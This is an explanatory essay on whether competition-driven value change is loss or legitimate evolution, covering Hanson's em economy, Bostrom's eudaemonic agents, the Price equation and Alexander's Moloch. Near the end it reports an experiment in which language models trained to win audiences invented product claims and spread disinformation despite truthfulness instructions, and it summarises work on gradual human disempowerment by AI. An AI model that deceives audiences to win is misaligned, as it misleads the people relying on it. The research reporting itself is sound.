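# Value change driven by competition: loss or legitimate evolution?

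## The question and the two main answers

When people compete for customers, land or converts, the winners can differ from the losers in values as well as skill. If the winners then raise more children, train more apprentices or found more firms, their values become more common, and later generations may hold values that earlier ones would have rejected. Philosophers, economists and writers on the long-term future disagree about how to judge such a change. Some see it as part of a process that has always gone on and that produced our present values. Others think a society could lose most of what made it worth having in this way, without anyone intending it.

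Suppose that in a town of weavers, most households stop work at dusk and spend their evenings on music, visits and their children, while one household in ten keeps weaving into the night. The late workers sell cheaper cloth, and their profits let them set up three new workshops for every two that an early-closing household can afford. The ratio of late-working to early-closing workshops therefore grows by half in each generation, and after eleven generations more than nine workshops in ten work late. Nobody had to change their mind. The last early closers sell their looms and leave. The people who remain are content, find the work absorbing, take pride in it, and feel rather sorry for ancestors who spent their evenings singing. An ancestor who visited would still think the town had lost something, and it is not obvious who is right.

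### The basic terms

A value here is something a person cares about for its own sake. The weavers' free evenings count as a value only if the households cared about them in that way. If a household rested at night only to weave better in the morning, the rest was a useful habit, and losing it did not change the household's values. Behaviour can also change while the value remains, as when a weaver works late to pay the rent but still longs for a free evening.

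Agents, groups or practices compete when they gain resources or successors at one another's expense. Successors can be children, but also a workshop's apprentices or a religion's converts. Selection is change in a population that happens because holders of some traits leave more successors than holders of others. Fitness is how well a trait, or its holder, does at leaving successors in a given environment, which includes laws and customs. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) points out that the way people set up a society partly determines which types are fit in it. Lamplight weaving, for example, would have brought no advantage if the town council had closed every workshop at dusk.

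A coordination failure is an outcome that all or most participants would reject, but that happens because none of them can safely act differently alone. Suppose even the late weavers would have liked to close at dusk, provided everyone did. Each household would still light its lamps, because it would lose its customers if it closed alone. People caught in a coordination failure know they want something else and can say so, whereas selection can continue until nobody who wants something else is left. The late weavers' contentment may therefore show that their life is good, or only that the people who would have hated it no longer live there.

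### What will happen, and whether it is good

Predicting what competition will do is separate from judging the result. Bostrom describes futures that he regards as disasters but says explicitly that he does not predict them. He thinks there is no strong reason for or against the assumption that evolution leads there by default. He wants to undermine confidence that past progress guarantees further progress, and he concludes that if the default course is bad, people could avoid it in the long run only by taking control of their own evolution.

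The best-known forecast in this literature is *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson works out in detail what an economy of copied human minds would look like. In a passage quoted by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Hanson expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and to at least 10 per cent overall. Alexander doubts that such minds will arrive before other forms of artificial intelligence, but he accepts most of what Hanson infers from the premise and recoils from the world Hanson describes. Where competition leads and whether to welcome it are therefore separate questions, and people who agree on one can disagree completely on the other.

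### Emulated minds

Both camps rely heavily on the case of emulated minds. An emulated mind, or em, is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain that would think and act as that person would, and that its operators could copy. Older writing calls it an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary. The language model might write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would draw on the memory itself or report that there was none. Likewise, an em should have the original person's concerns, while the diary model would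 only imitate how the person wrote about them.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains how engineers might build an em without understanding the brain as a whole. Researchers would first learn how small units, such as synapses or cells, change state as they interact with their neighbours. They would then take one person's brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported that scientists had basic models of nearly all the neurons of a small worm and of the fruit fly. It estimated that emulating a human brain was a few decades away.

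Hanson assumes that engineers can make only a modest set of tweaks to an em's mind and cannot usefully reorganise it, because they don't understand how it works as a whole. An em economy would therefore begin with recognisably human values, and much of the change in those values would come from choosing whose minds to copy.

Copying transforms the economy. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and receives an offer to pay for a copy of her. She has no particular wish for company of her own kind, but she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. It would if its wages, together with any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living. When wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start life in debt for its own hardware and still be glad to exist. So she keeps agreeing to copies until the wage for contract lawyers falls to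 her minimum. Most uploads might refuse to think this way, but the few who accept the reasoning can fill the market with their copies unless someone forcibly stops them. Many of the original contract lawyers lose their work, and copies of one woman now make up a large share of the profession.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson stated where wages would settle. In symbols of convenience, the wage w for a type of job comes to

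w = h + T/n + p

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies that share that cost, and p is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Training that costs a million dollars adds only ten dollars to the cost of each em if the employer makes a hundred thousand copies. With many copies and real rivalry, h is most of what remains. Hanson estimates that once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs, and a thousand useful tweaks exist, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Strong global regulation of copying could stop this, he adds, but it would need a great deal of surveillance.

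An employer who can copy anyone has no reason to copy the second-best candidate. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human. He expects their members to be workaholics who put in perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), asked why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, people with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they would, predictions based on how typical humans behave start from a false assumption, since typical humans would make up little of the population.

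Ems also speed up selection. Eleven generations of weavers take about three centuries, and Hanson thinks human reproduction is too slow for Darwinian evolution to keep up with the present pace of economic change. A copied mind needs no childhood, and Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less, so eleven doublings could fit into a few weeks. Values that would take centuries to change in human families might then change while people who remember the old ones are still alive.

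### The two answers

Hanson asks people to judge their descendants without privileging present values. He thinks people tend to credit moral progress for their differences from their ancestors, and underestimate how much those differences come from adapting to new circumstances. Circumstances will change again in the next era, so descendants will also differ, in ways that people today find repellent. In the em world Hanson describes, wages barely cover the cost of living. But ems need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, and most of them think it good to be an em. He compares the reader to a parent whose children have rejected the family's values. He accepts that the parent may disown them, but thinks the parent should first try hard to see things from their side.

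Bostrom and Alexander answer that competition can remove everything worth having. Selection favours whatever leaves successors, and nothing guarantees that this will keep including the things people value. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those that keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake, such as humour, love, art and play. If agents without these traits are more efficient, they may displace the eudaemonic ones, and technology and wealth could go on growing in a world with nobody in it to benefit. Alexander describes a similar process in the economy. Companies replace workers, then managers, then investors and customers, each time to gain efficiency, until machines trade with machines for no further purpose. He places the em world at an early stage of this process. He also objects to the habit of approving future values in advance, which he thinks people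 keep up only by refusing to imagine values that would really shock them.

The two answers are closer in places than this suggests. Hanson asks readers to try to sympathize with the em future before they judge it, but he leaves the judgment to them. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he grants that readers who reject that future may be right that doing so keeps them true to their core values. In his reply to the review, Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, he says that he is not offering "any long term assurances" and calls it quite reasonable to worry about what people will lose along with what they gain. Alexander concedes that on utilitarian grounds, which count only the balance of happiness and suffering, it is hard to fault a world of people who are really happy to work eighteen hours a day.

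The two sides also do not always have the same future in mind. Hanson defends conscious workers who find their lives worth living. The worst of Bostrom's futures contains no conscious beings, so Hanson's request for sympathy does not apply to it. They really disagree about the cases in between, in which the successors are conscious and satisfied but care about very little besides their work. The lamplight weavers are a mild example.

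### The order of the judgement

Judging such a case takes several steps and has to start with what changed and why. The town's evenings may have disappeared because people stopped caring about them, or because people who still cared could not keep them up. The cause may have been competition or something else, such as cheap lamp oil. The problem fully arises only if values really changed and competition drove the change.

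The next arguments, if any of them succeeds, would settle every case at once, including those of the weavers and the ems. On one side, people accept the value changes of the past, and present values are themselves products of selection, so perhaps nobody living now has standing to complain. On the other, a future whose values differ only slightly from present ones might lose nearly everything that matters.

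If none does, the judgement needs a standard, such as the successors' own satisfaction, what the predecessors would have approved after fuller information and careful thought, or the survival of consciousness and of activities enjoyed for their own sake. These standards can give different results for the same town. The em economy is a harder case for them, because employers there choose which minds will exist, partly based on how willing those minds are to work.

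The question of what to do comes last because even if the change is clearly a loss, that does not settle how to respond. People alive now could leave their descendants free to form their own values, or they could try to determine or limit those values. Controlling values in this way requires enough power to restrain competition, and whoever has that power may lock in the wrong values for a very long time.

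## Finding out which values changed and whether competition changed them

Very different histories can produce the same weavers' town, so it is hard to tell whether the townspeople's values changed and, if they did, whether competition changed them.

### Changes in behaviour, in means and in values

Suppose a couple close their shop on Sundays because they value having one day a week together. A rival starts opening on Sundays and they lose customers, so they open too. Their behaviour has changed, but they still value the day together and would close again at once if every other shop did. Years later their daughter runs the shop, and the council orders all shops to close on Sundays. She wouldn't lose customers to rivals by closing, but she finds the day empty and petitions the council to lift the rule, because she doesn't share the value her parents placed on it.

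Lending at interest is a good case of changed means. The historian Norman Jones describes how medieval canon lawyers adapted Greek and Roman ideas into a body of Church law against usury. Catholics today earn interest on their savings, but the legal historian John Noonan, quoted in Catholic Answers' *Did the Church Change Its Stance on Usury?*, argues that the core teaching was always the narrower one that it is sinful to profit from a loan without a just title to the profit. In his view, that teaching has stayed the same since 1200, while the account of which titles are just has developed. When most borrowers were poor people in trouble, a lender who charged interest profited from their hardship. But a lender who funds a merchant's ship gives up a profit he could have made elsewhere, and charging for that exploits nobody. Someone who consistently cares about not exploiting the needy can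 therefore condemn interest in the first economy and accept it in the second.

Catholic Answers defends Church teaching, so it has a stake in finding continuity, and the continuity is not complete. Aristotle and many of his medieval readers also thought it unnatural for money to breed money. People who objected to interest for that reason, regardless of who gained or lost by it, held a value that has nearly disappeared.

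Two questions help to sort such cases. The first is whether people would return to the old practice if it had no disadvantages. If so, only their behaviour has changed. The second is whether they would return to it if they shared their ancestors' beliefs about how the world works. If so, they have changed their means of pursuing the same end. If the answer to both is no, they have probably stopped caring about whatever the practice was for.

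Most of the numbers on value change come from surveys, which are rarely designed to identify which values changed or whether competition changed them. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, tracked beliefs about gender roles in 78 countries using answers about women's right to paid work, the importance of university for girls and boys, and women's suitability as political leaders. A man who comes to think that women lead as well as men may have changed only his opinion of women's abilities, and not how much he cares about good government.

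### Five causes

A value can become rarer because people who hold it lose their place to people who don't. This is displacement, and it happened to the early-closing weavers.

People may also imitate winners. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* lists three ways in which one group's culture can replace another's: the group grows faster, its neighbours copy it, or it wins a direct conflict over resources, such as a war. Faster growth and conquest change who makes up the population, whereas copying changes how the existing people live. The neighbours may not know which of the group's ways made it successful, so they can copy its values along with its techniques.

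The same people may also respond to new circumstances, including competition. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 online experiments, each designed by a different research team with a competitive and a non-competitive version. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the versions. On average, people behaved slightly worse under competition, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the results varied considerably between designs. If the designs' true effects are normally distributed around that average, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Because assignment was random, the difference cannot come from replacing one sort of person with another. But the teams measured conduct, mostly cheating and generosity, and a participant may cheat for a bonus without any change in her values.

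Values can also change through reasoned persuasion, which requires no threat from a rival. A man brought up to care only about his own countrymen may start to care about foreigners after a friend asks him what difference a border makes to someone in pain. The change may even leave him worse off.

Values also change at random. A hamlet may have only three musical families, and a fever may happen to kill two of them. Children misunderstand what their parents cared about, and small misunderstandings can add up over generations without giving anyone an advantage.

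### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, found a way to split any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

To use it, we compare a population at two dates and link each person in the later population to someone in the earlier one, who may be her ancestor, her teacher or her own earlier self. For each earlier person, z is 1 if she holds the value and 0 if she doesn't. The average, z̄, is the share of people who hold the value, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. The number of successors a person leaves is w, and its average is w̄. Δz is the change from a person's own z to the average z among her successors.

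Cov(w,z), the covariance of w and z, is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. It is positive if holders leave more successors than other people do, and negative if they leave fewer. E(wΔz) is the average of wΔz over the earlier population, so a change among someone's successors counts for more if that person has many of them. Dividing by w̄ turns both terms into shares of the later population.

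Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in a few lines. Each earlier person contributes w successors whose average trait is z + Δz, so the later share of holders is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the earlier share, z̄, gives

Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄]/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

and the expression in square brackets is the covariance. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Nothing in the derivation depends on how values, genes or people work, which is why the equation always holds, and also why it predicts nothing by itself. It is a way of keeping accounts for a change that has already happened.

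In a town of 100 people, half care about free evenings. These 50 holders leave an average of 1.0 successor each, the others leave 1.2, and all successors share the values of the person they succeed. The next generation has 50 holders and 60 others, so the share of holders falls from 50 to 45.5 per cent. In the equation, w̄ is 1.1 and the average of wz is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 − 1.1 × 0.5 = −0.05, and dividing by 1.1 gives −0.0455. The second term is zero because values don't change between a person and their successors.

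A second town has 110 people, of whom 55 care about free evenings. Everyone leaves exactly one successor, but five of the 55 holders (one in eleven) give the value up. Now the covariance is zero, and the second term is 0.5 × (−1/11) = −0.0455. This town also ends up with 50 holders among 110 people, so you can't tell from the final count which history it had.

Watching the trend for longer doesn't tell us much about its cause either. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with each singer learning from five singers of the previous generation. Three runs produced almost identical graphs of average song complexity, though the causes differed. In the first, simple songs attracted more pupils, so selection made songs simpler. In the second, there was no selection because pupils chose their teachers at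 random, but they forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable, which made songs simpler. In the third, selection favoured complexity because singers of complex songs attracted the most pupils, but the pupils forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway.

The two terms also pull in opposite directions in real populations. *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (Vogl and Freese, 2020) found that Americans with more siblings were more likely to oppose same-sex marriage. Vogl and Freese reweighted survey answers so that each family of origin counted once, however many children it had raised. Across surveys from 2004 to 2018, opposition averaged 41 per cent, against 38 per cent in the reweighted figures, so larger families had added about three points. Opposition still fell from 58 to 25 per cent over those years, so a prediction based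 only on differences in family size would have got the direction of change wrong.

### Selection without competition, and competition without visible selection

The first term can include change that competition did not cause, and the second can include change that it did.

People who hold a value can leave fewer successors than others without losing any to competitors. Akaliyski and colleagues estimate that average support for gender equality among the world's adults rose from 52.7 to 55.2 on a 100-point scale between 1995 and 2022. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the population, support would have reached 57.0. Faster growth in less egalitarian countries held the average down, which is selection by the equation's definition. But a large family in one country does not take children away from a family in another, and showing that the growing populations gained at the others' expense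 would take further evidence. Luck can also affect the first term. If a fever happens to kill the musical families, the covariance is negative even though being musical did not make them more likely to die. Gardner removes luck by replacing the number of successors a person actually left with the number she could have expected, averaged over everything that might have happened. This is difficult in practice because historians can observe only what did happen.

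The second term can hide competition completely. Suppose that the 110 people of the second town work in 22 weaving shops with five weavers each, and that half the shops close at dusk. One early-closing shop goes bankrupt. Its five weavers find work in late shops and, over the years, come to share their new workmates' feelings about evenings. The unit chosen determines which term includes the effect of this bankruptcy. If the unit is a person, everyone has one successor, their later self, and the whole change falls in the second term. If the unit is a workshop, weighted by its staff, the early closers shrank from 55 weavers to 50 while the late shops grew from 55 to 60. The late shops therefore left 1.2 times as many successors as the early ones, the same ratio as in the first town, and the whole change falls in the first term.

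Competition could change the five weavers' values even if they all kept their jobs. They may see a neighbour ruined, start working late out of fear, and find after ten years that they no longer miss their evenings. Or they may admire the richest weaver in town and copy him. Nettle counts everyone who learns from a person as that person's successor, which would put this copying in the first term. If each weaver is instead counted as his own successor, it belongs in the second. Nettle also doubts that successors can always be counted. People who argue for years change each other's minds, and so many people may have slightly influenced someone's moral views that it makes no sense to call any of them the parent.

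### What evidence would tell the causes apart

The equation is therefore not enough without evidence about who changed, when, and under what pressure. In the second column of the table, each adult counts as her own successor for as long as she stays in the population.

| Cause | Term | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | First | People who stay keep their values; holders close down, leave or have fewer successors |
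| Imitation of winners | Second | People change soon after a rival succeeds, and copy his harmless habits as well |
| New circumstances | Second | People change under the same pressure whether or not they know of a winner to copy; some change back when it lifts |
| Persuasion by reasons | Second | People change after meeting an argument, even when the change costs them something |
| Random change | Either | Similar towns go different ways, and small ones change the most |

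Records that follow the same people over time are especially useful. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used American surveys that questioned the same adults three times, about two years apart. For each of 536 sets of answers, they compared a model in which people stray only temporarily from a settled disposition with one in which changes last. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and lasting change in 16 per cent, with the rest unclear. If most attitudes are fixed before adulthood, societies change their attitudes mainly as new generations replace old ones. This doesn't show whether families with certain values had more children or whether children everywhere grew up differently from their parents. Four years is also a short time in which to detect change in adults. *Change in personal culture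 over the life course* (2023) points to evidence from longer-running surveys that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Bankruptcy may well be one such transition.

Knowing who changed does not show that competition caused the change. Economists have a similar problem with productivity, which tends to be higher where competition is stiffer. *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus, 2020) tests two explanations in the ready-mix concrete industry. Competition may make managers less slack, or it may drive unproductive plants out of business and so raise the average. Both are effects of competition, and both can be detected by comparing places that have more of it with places that have less. For the weavers, this would mean finding towns with the same lamp oil, schools and preachers, some open to outside cloth and some protected from it. If people stopped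 caring about evenings only in the open towns, competition probably drove the change, whichever term it falls in. Such neat comparisons are seldom available, which is one reason scholars still dispute what caused the values of the industrial era.

The order of events is often easier to establish. If weavers worked late for years, complained about it, and only then stopped minding, the pressure probably came first and their values followed. Something other than competition changed their values if they had lost interest in free evenings before any rival started working late.

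### When the cause affects the verdict

Some standards can be applied without knowing which values changed or whether competition changed them. Someone who judges the town by how satisfied its present inhabitants are needs to know only how satisfied they are. The same goes for someone who asks whether the successors are conscious and still do things they enjoy for their own sake. Knowing the cause can help predict where the town is heading, but the cause doesn't make the present town better or worse. The past does matter to someone who also counts what happened along the way, because a household that lost its looms and had to emigrate was worse off, however content its replacements are.

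If the standard is what the early closers would have approved after fuller information and careful thought, the cause of the change is evidence of whether it meets that standard. When they changed their minds for good reasons, they went through something close to what the standard describes, so their new view counts in favour of the change. When they went bankrupt, nobody learned what they would have approved. Imitation falls in between, because a rival's success gives people information, but mostly about how to sell cloth and very little about what an evening at home is worth.

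When people judge a value change by how it happened, its cause affects their judgment. Someone may accept the change if a town's residents gave up their free evenings after free discussion, but object if residents of an identical town did so under threat of ruin.

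## How competition can remove what people value

The weavers' town lost its free evenings because keeping them reduced sales. According to the case for loss, competition could remove almost anything people care about in the same way, and the conditions that have prevented this so far may not last.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom argues against the view that further evolution will probably be good because its results so far have been good. He calls this view Panglossian, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Its supporters point out that evolution has led from simple replicators to creatures with minds and language, and that in recent centuries technology and better institutions have given billions of people longer and richer lives.

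Bostrom objects that past success may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arises, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. All observers would then live on the remaining planets and could look back on a long run of success. They would see such a run whether success was likely or very unlikely, so it is weak evidence about the odds.

He also objects that a good trend can end even if luck did not cause it, and most of the paper develops this point. He describes two futures in which organisation and intelligence keep growing while the things people value disappear.

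In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, some people become ems and copy themselves. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of an em's mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners. An em who has to do her accounts can rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping up the skill herself. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an executive module that reads her goals and runs her personal life. Some ems prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and fall behind. Eventually the economy may consist of single modules and vast networks of them, with no complete human-like mind left.

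Bostrom admits that this may not work, because a mathematics module might function well only with a language module that fits it. Bundles about the size of a human mind would then stay the most efficient. But the human mind may be the best design only because human neurons can't be copied at will or connected to another brain at high speed. He sees no good reason to be confident that it would stay the best without those limits.

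For Bostrom, whether this would be a loss depends on consciousness. People value companies and states only for what they do for human beings, and a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does not wrong that part. If neither the modules nor their networks are conscious, nobody is left to benefit. He does not object to silicon minds, provided they are conscious. The scenario shows only that a competitive economy could lose consciousness without anyone having a business reason to keep it, and leaves open whether the networks would be conscious.

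In the other scenario, which he calls "all work and no fun", the workers are conscious. Their fitness is highest when they work incessantly at repetitive tasks to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Love, jokes, sport, parenting and philosophy disappear because they take time and bring no advantage.

### Why present motives may not last

People enjoy these things now because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors reproduce. Bostrom argues that this link has already weakened, leaving humans in what he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. Someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but hardly anyone does, since few people care about reproductive success as such. They want sex, company and a few children, and in rich countries they have far fewer children than they could support.

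Bostrom expects that if technology and society stopped changing, people's desires would adapt to them. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or feel an instinctive aversion to contraception. Culture could produce the same result faster. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

People now have room for things that do nothing for fitness because their income exceeds the cost of living. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. This has happened for two centuries, partly because people reproduce slowly and don't much want large families. Ems who copied themselves freely would remove both limits on population growth. Bostrom calculates that even if they spread in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only with the square of elapsed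 time, while their numbers could grow exponentially. Income would then fall to about the cost of living, as in Hanson's em economy.

The disequilibrium does not fully explain play and art, because people were already dancing and joking in the Pleistocene, long before contraception or modern wealth. A common explanation is that such behaviour advertises qualities that others cannot see directly. Being funny may require a quick and healthy mind, just as a peacock must be fit to survive with an extravagant tail. If so, play and art might survive in a far more competitive world because they would still advertise those qualities.

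Bostrom doubts that extravagant displays such as music and witty conversation would survive as a way to prove one's qualities, though he cannot rule it out. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and emulated minds would reproduce by copying. There may also be more efficient ways to prove one's qualities. A bank already relies more on a customer's financial statements than on his Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need witty conversation as evidence. Some extravagant displays also have little value in themselves, so future agents might drop music but keep customs like the potlatch, a ceremony at which rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of accumulated wealth.

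### Losing everything, or only a share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. Rivals may take their resources until the agents die out, or the agents may survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of total population and wealth keeps shrinking.

Suppose a world starts with 99 eudaemonic agents and one rival. The eudaemonic agents increase by 1 per cent in each period and the rival's line by 2 per cent. After n periods there are

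99 × (1.01/1.02)ⁿ

eudaemonic agents for every rival. The number falls to one when n = ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01), which is about 466.

| Periods | Eudaemonic agents | Rivals | Eudaemonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 466 | about 10,200 | about 10,200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 2.1 million | about 398 million | 0.5% |

When the two groups are equal in size, there are about 100 times as many eudaemonic agents as at the start, and after 1,000 periods there are about 21,000 times as many. Nobody has robbed or displaced them. If both groups could keep growing this way forever, it would be hard to say what the eudaemonic agents had lost, because there would be just as many of them if their rivals had never existed.

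But resources are finite. Suppose this world can support only 20,400 agents, the total when the two groups are equal in number. Every further gain by the rivals then reduces the number of eudaemonic agents. If the rivals keep the same relative advantage, fewer than one eudaemonic agent will remain after about another thousand periods. Secure property rights might prevent this and keep the world evenly divided. Even then, the eudaemonic agents would have lost half of what they could have had, because without rivals they would have filled the whole world by about period 536.

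Bostrom calls the outcome a disaster even if eudaemonic agents survive, because their rivals use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to more meaningful use. Property rights protect only what someone already owns, and the more efficient rivals would reach unclaimed territory first. The argument depends on the premise that people should care about good lives that never come to exist. Someone who counts only harm to existing agents has little to regret as long as those agents keep what they own.

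Bostrom wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources in total as possible, so he doesn't consider a shrinking share bad in itself. He allows that other agents could help them get more. For example, robots that own property but feel nothing might enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents have more resources despite holding a smaller share.

### Alexander's trap

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, applies similar reasoning to ordinary life. Moloch is an ancient god who, in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, represents everything cruel in industrial civilisation. Alexander uses the name for a process that nobody controls. People competing for some goal get a chance to do better by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse drop out. Once everyone left has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but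 all of them are worse off.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so together they wipe out all profit. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If k farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − k. When everyone filters, each farm earns $700. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 regardless of how many others have done the same. Once 400 have switched off, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and those who still filter earn $300. The owners sign a pact to filter, but one stays out and earns $999, and the pact begins to fall apart.

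In another example, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Their population grows to 10,000, the most the island can feed. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

Alexander presents these as cases of the same trap, but only the island involves value change. The fish farms are a coordination failure, which an inspector could end at any time by fining offenders more than $299 a month. But if an inspector reached the island late, no rats who wanted time for art would be left.

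### Four restraints and what technology does to them

Alexander gives four reasons why most people do not live like the last rats, one of which is spare resources. He compares the present to the feast after a dead whale sinks to the barren sea floor. The first animals to arrive have more than they can eat, but their numbers grow until the food is gone. Technology has produced the current surplus, but if we could make new agents quickly, they would use it up.

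Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who neither feeds his slaves nor lets them sleep gets less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable at some point. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who writes that masters in the ancient world often paid their slaves wages and let them buy their freedom, because skilled work was hard to supervise. Drugs that replace sleep or tracking devices that prevent escape would weaken such limits, and robot workers would remove them.

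Many competitions also reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and offer terms that workers will accept. Alexander thinks this lasts only as long as pleasing people is profitable. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill, and nobody else knows, the customers' health no longer affects its sales. If a machine can pick the beans, the workers' wishes no longer affect its costs. People whose work nobody needs may also have little money to spend, so companies would have less reason to please them as customers.

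Coordination, the last of the four, is the only one Alexander considers a good reason for hope. Governments, guilds and even groups of friends can change people's incentives by punishing those who break an agreement. But officials compete for votes and promotion, so they can fall into competitive traps themselves. Technology can make coordination easier, but it can also give more power to those who refuse to join in.

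### An experiment with competing language models

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small part of this argument. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. Another language model then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who gave their thoughts on the messages and chose between them.

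In one method, El and Zou trained the model to produce messages like those most of the audience chose. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what audience members thought. They then used a stronger model to check new messages for misleading claims and other harms. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent means the trained model did no better than its untrained version.

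| Model and task | Win rate of trained model | Harm checked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
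| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour became more common. The models behaved this way despite instructions to stay truthful. The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

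Winning and harm are less closely linked than the name "Moloch's Bargain" suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation. Across both models, both training methods and all five categories, 18 of 20 measurements of harm rose. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, only 13 of 20 rose, although the trained models' average gains in sales and elections were larger. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every version with both audiences. Some of the change may come from the extra training itself, so it would help to compare these models with others trained on randomly chosen messages.

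The experiment supports one step in Alexander's argument. Choosing winners can make honesty rarer when the audience rewards persuasion and cannot check the facts, even if nobody set out to reward lying. But real customers can return the watch case, and El and Zou suggest that people with outside knowledge might punish invented claims. The experiment also measured only what the models wrote, so it leaves open whether they cared about honesty for its own sake, and therefore whether any value changed. Its result is closer to the case of the couple who opened their shop on Sundays because a rival did than to that of their daughter, who no longer saw the point of closing.

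### Losing influence and losing values

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that a similar process could happen to whole societies, with people losing influence over the systems that run them through many small steps. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or openly hostile AI systems. This extends Alexander's point about the coffee plantation. An institution that needs people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers has a reason to care what they want, and each task it hands to a machine weakens that reason.

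People could keep all their current values but lose the influence to act on them. Some writers use the term value erosion for the loss of the values themselves, which happens if agents who care mainly about growth keep gaining on those who spend resources on other things. Losing influence can lead to value erosion, because parents with little influence over schools, media and work will find it harder to pass on what they care about.

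*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists new competitive pressures as a challenge separate from AI takeover and value lock-in. It argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people would still think and negotiate at their present speed. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Coordination would suffer most, because people need time to agree on rules and find out who is breaking them.

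*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a few decades, institutions would have time to adapt, and people might keep enough economic power to influence decisions.

### How strong competition has to be

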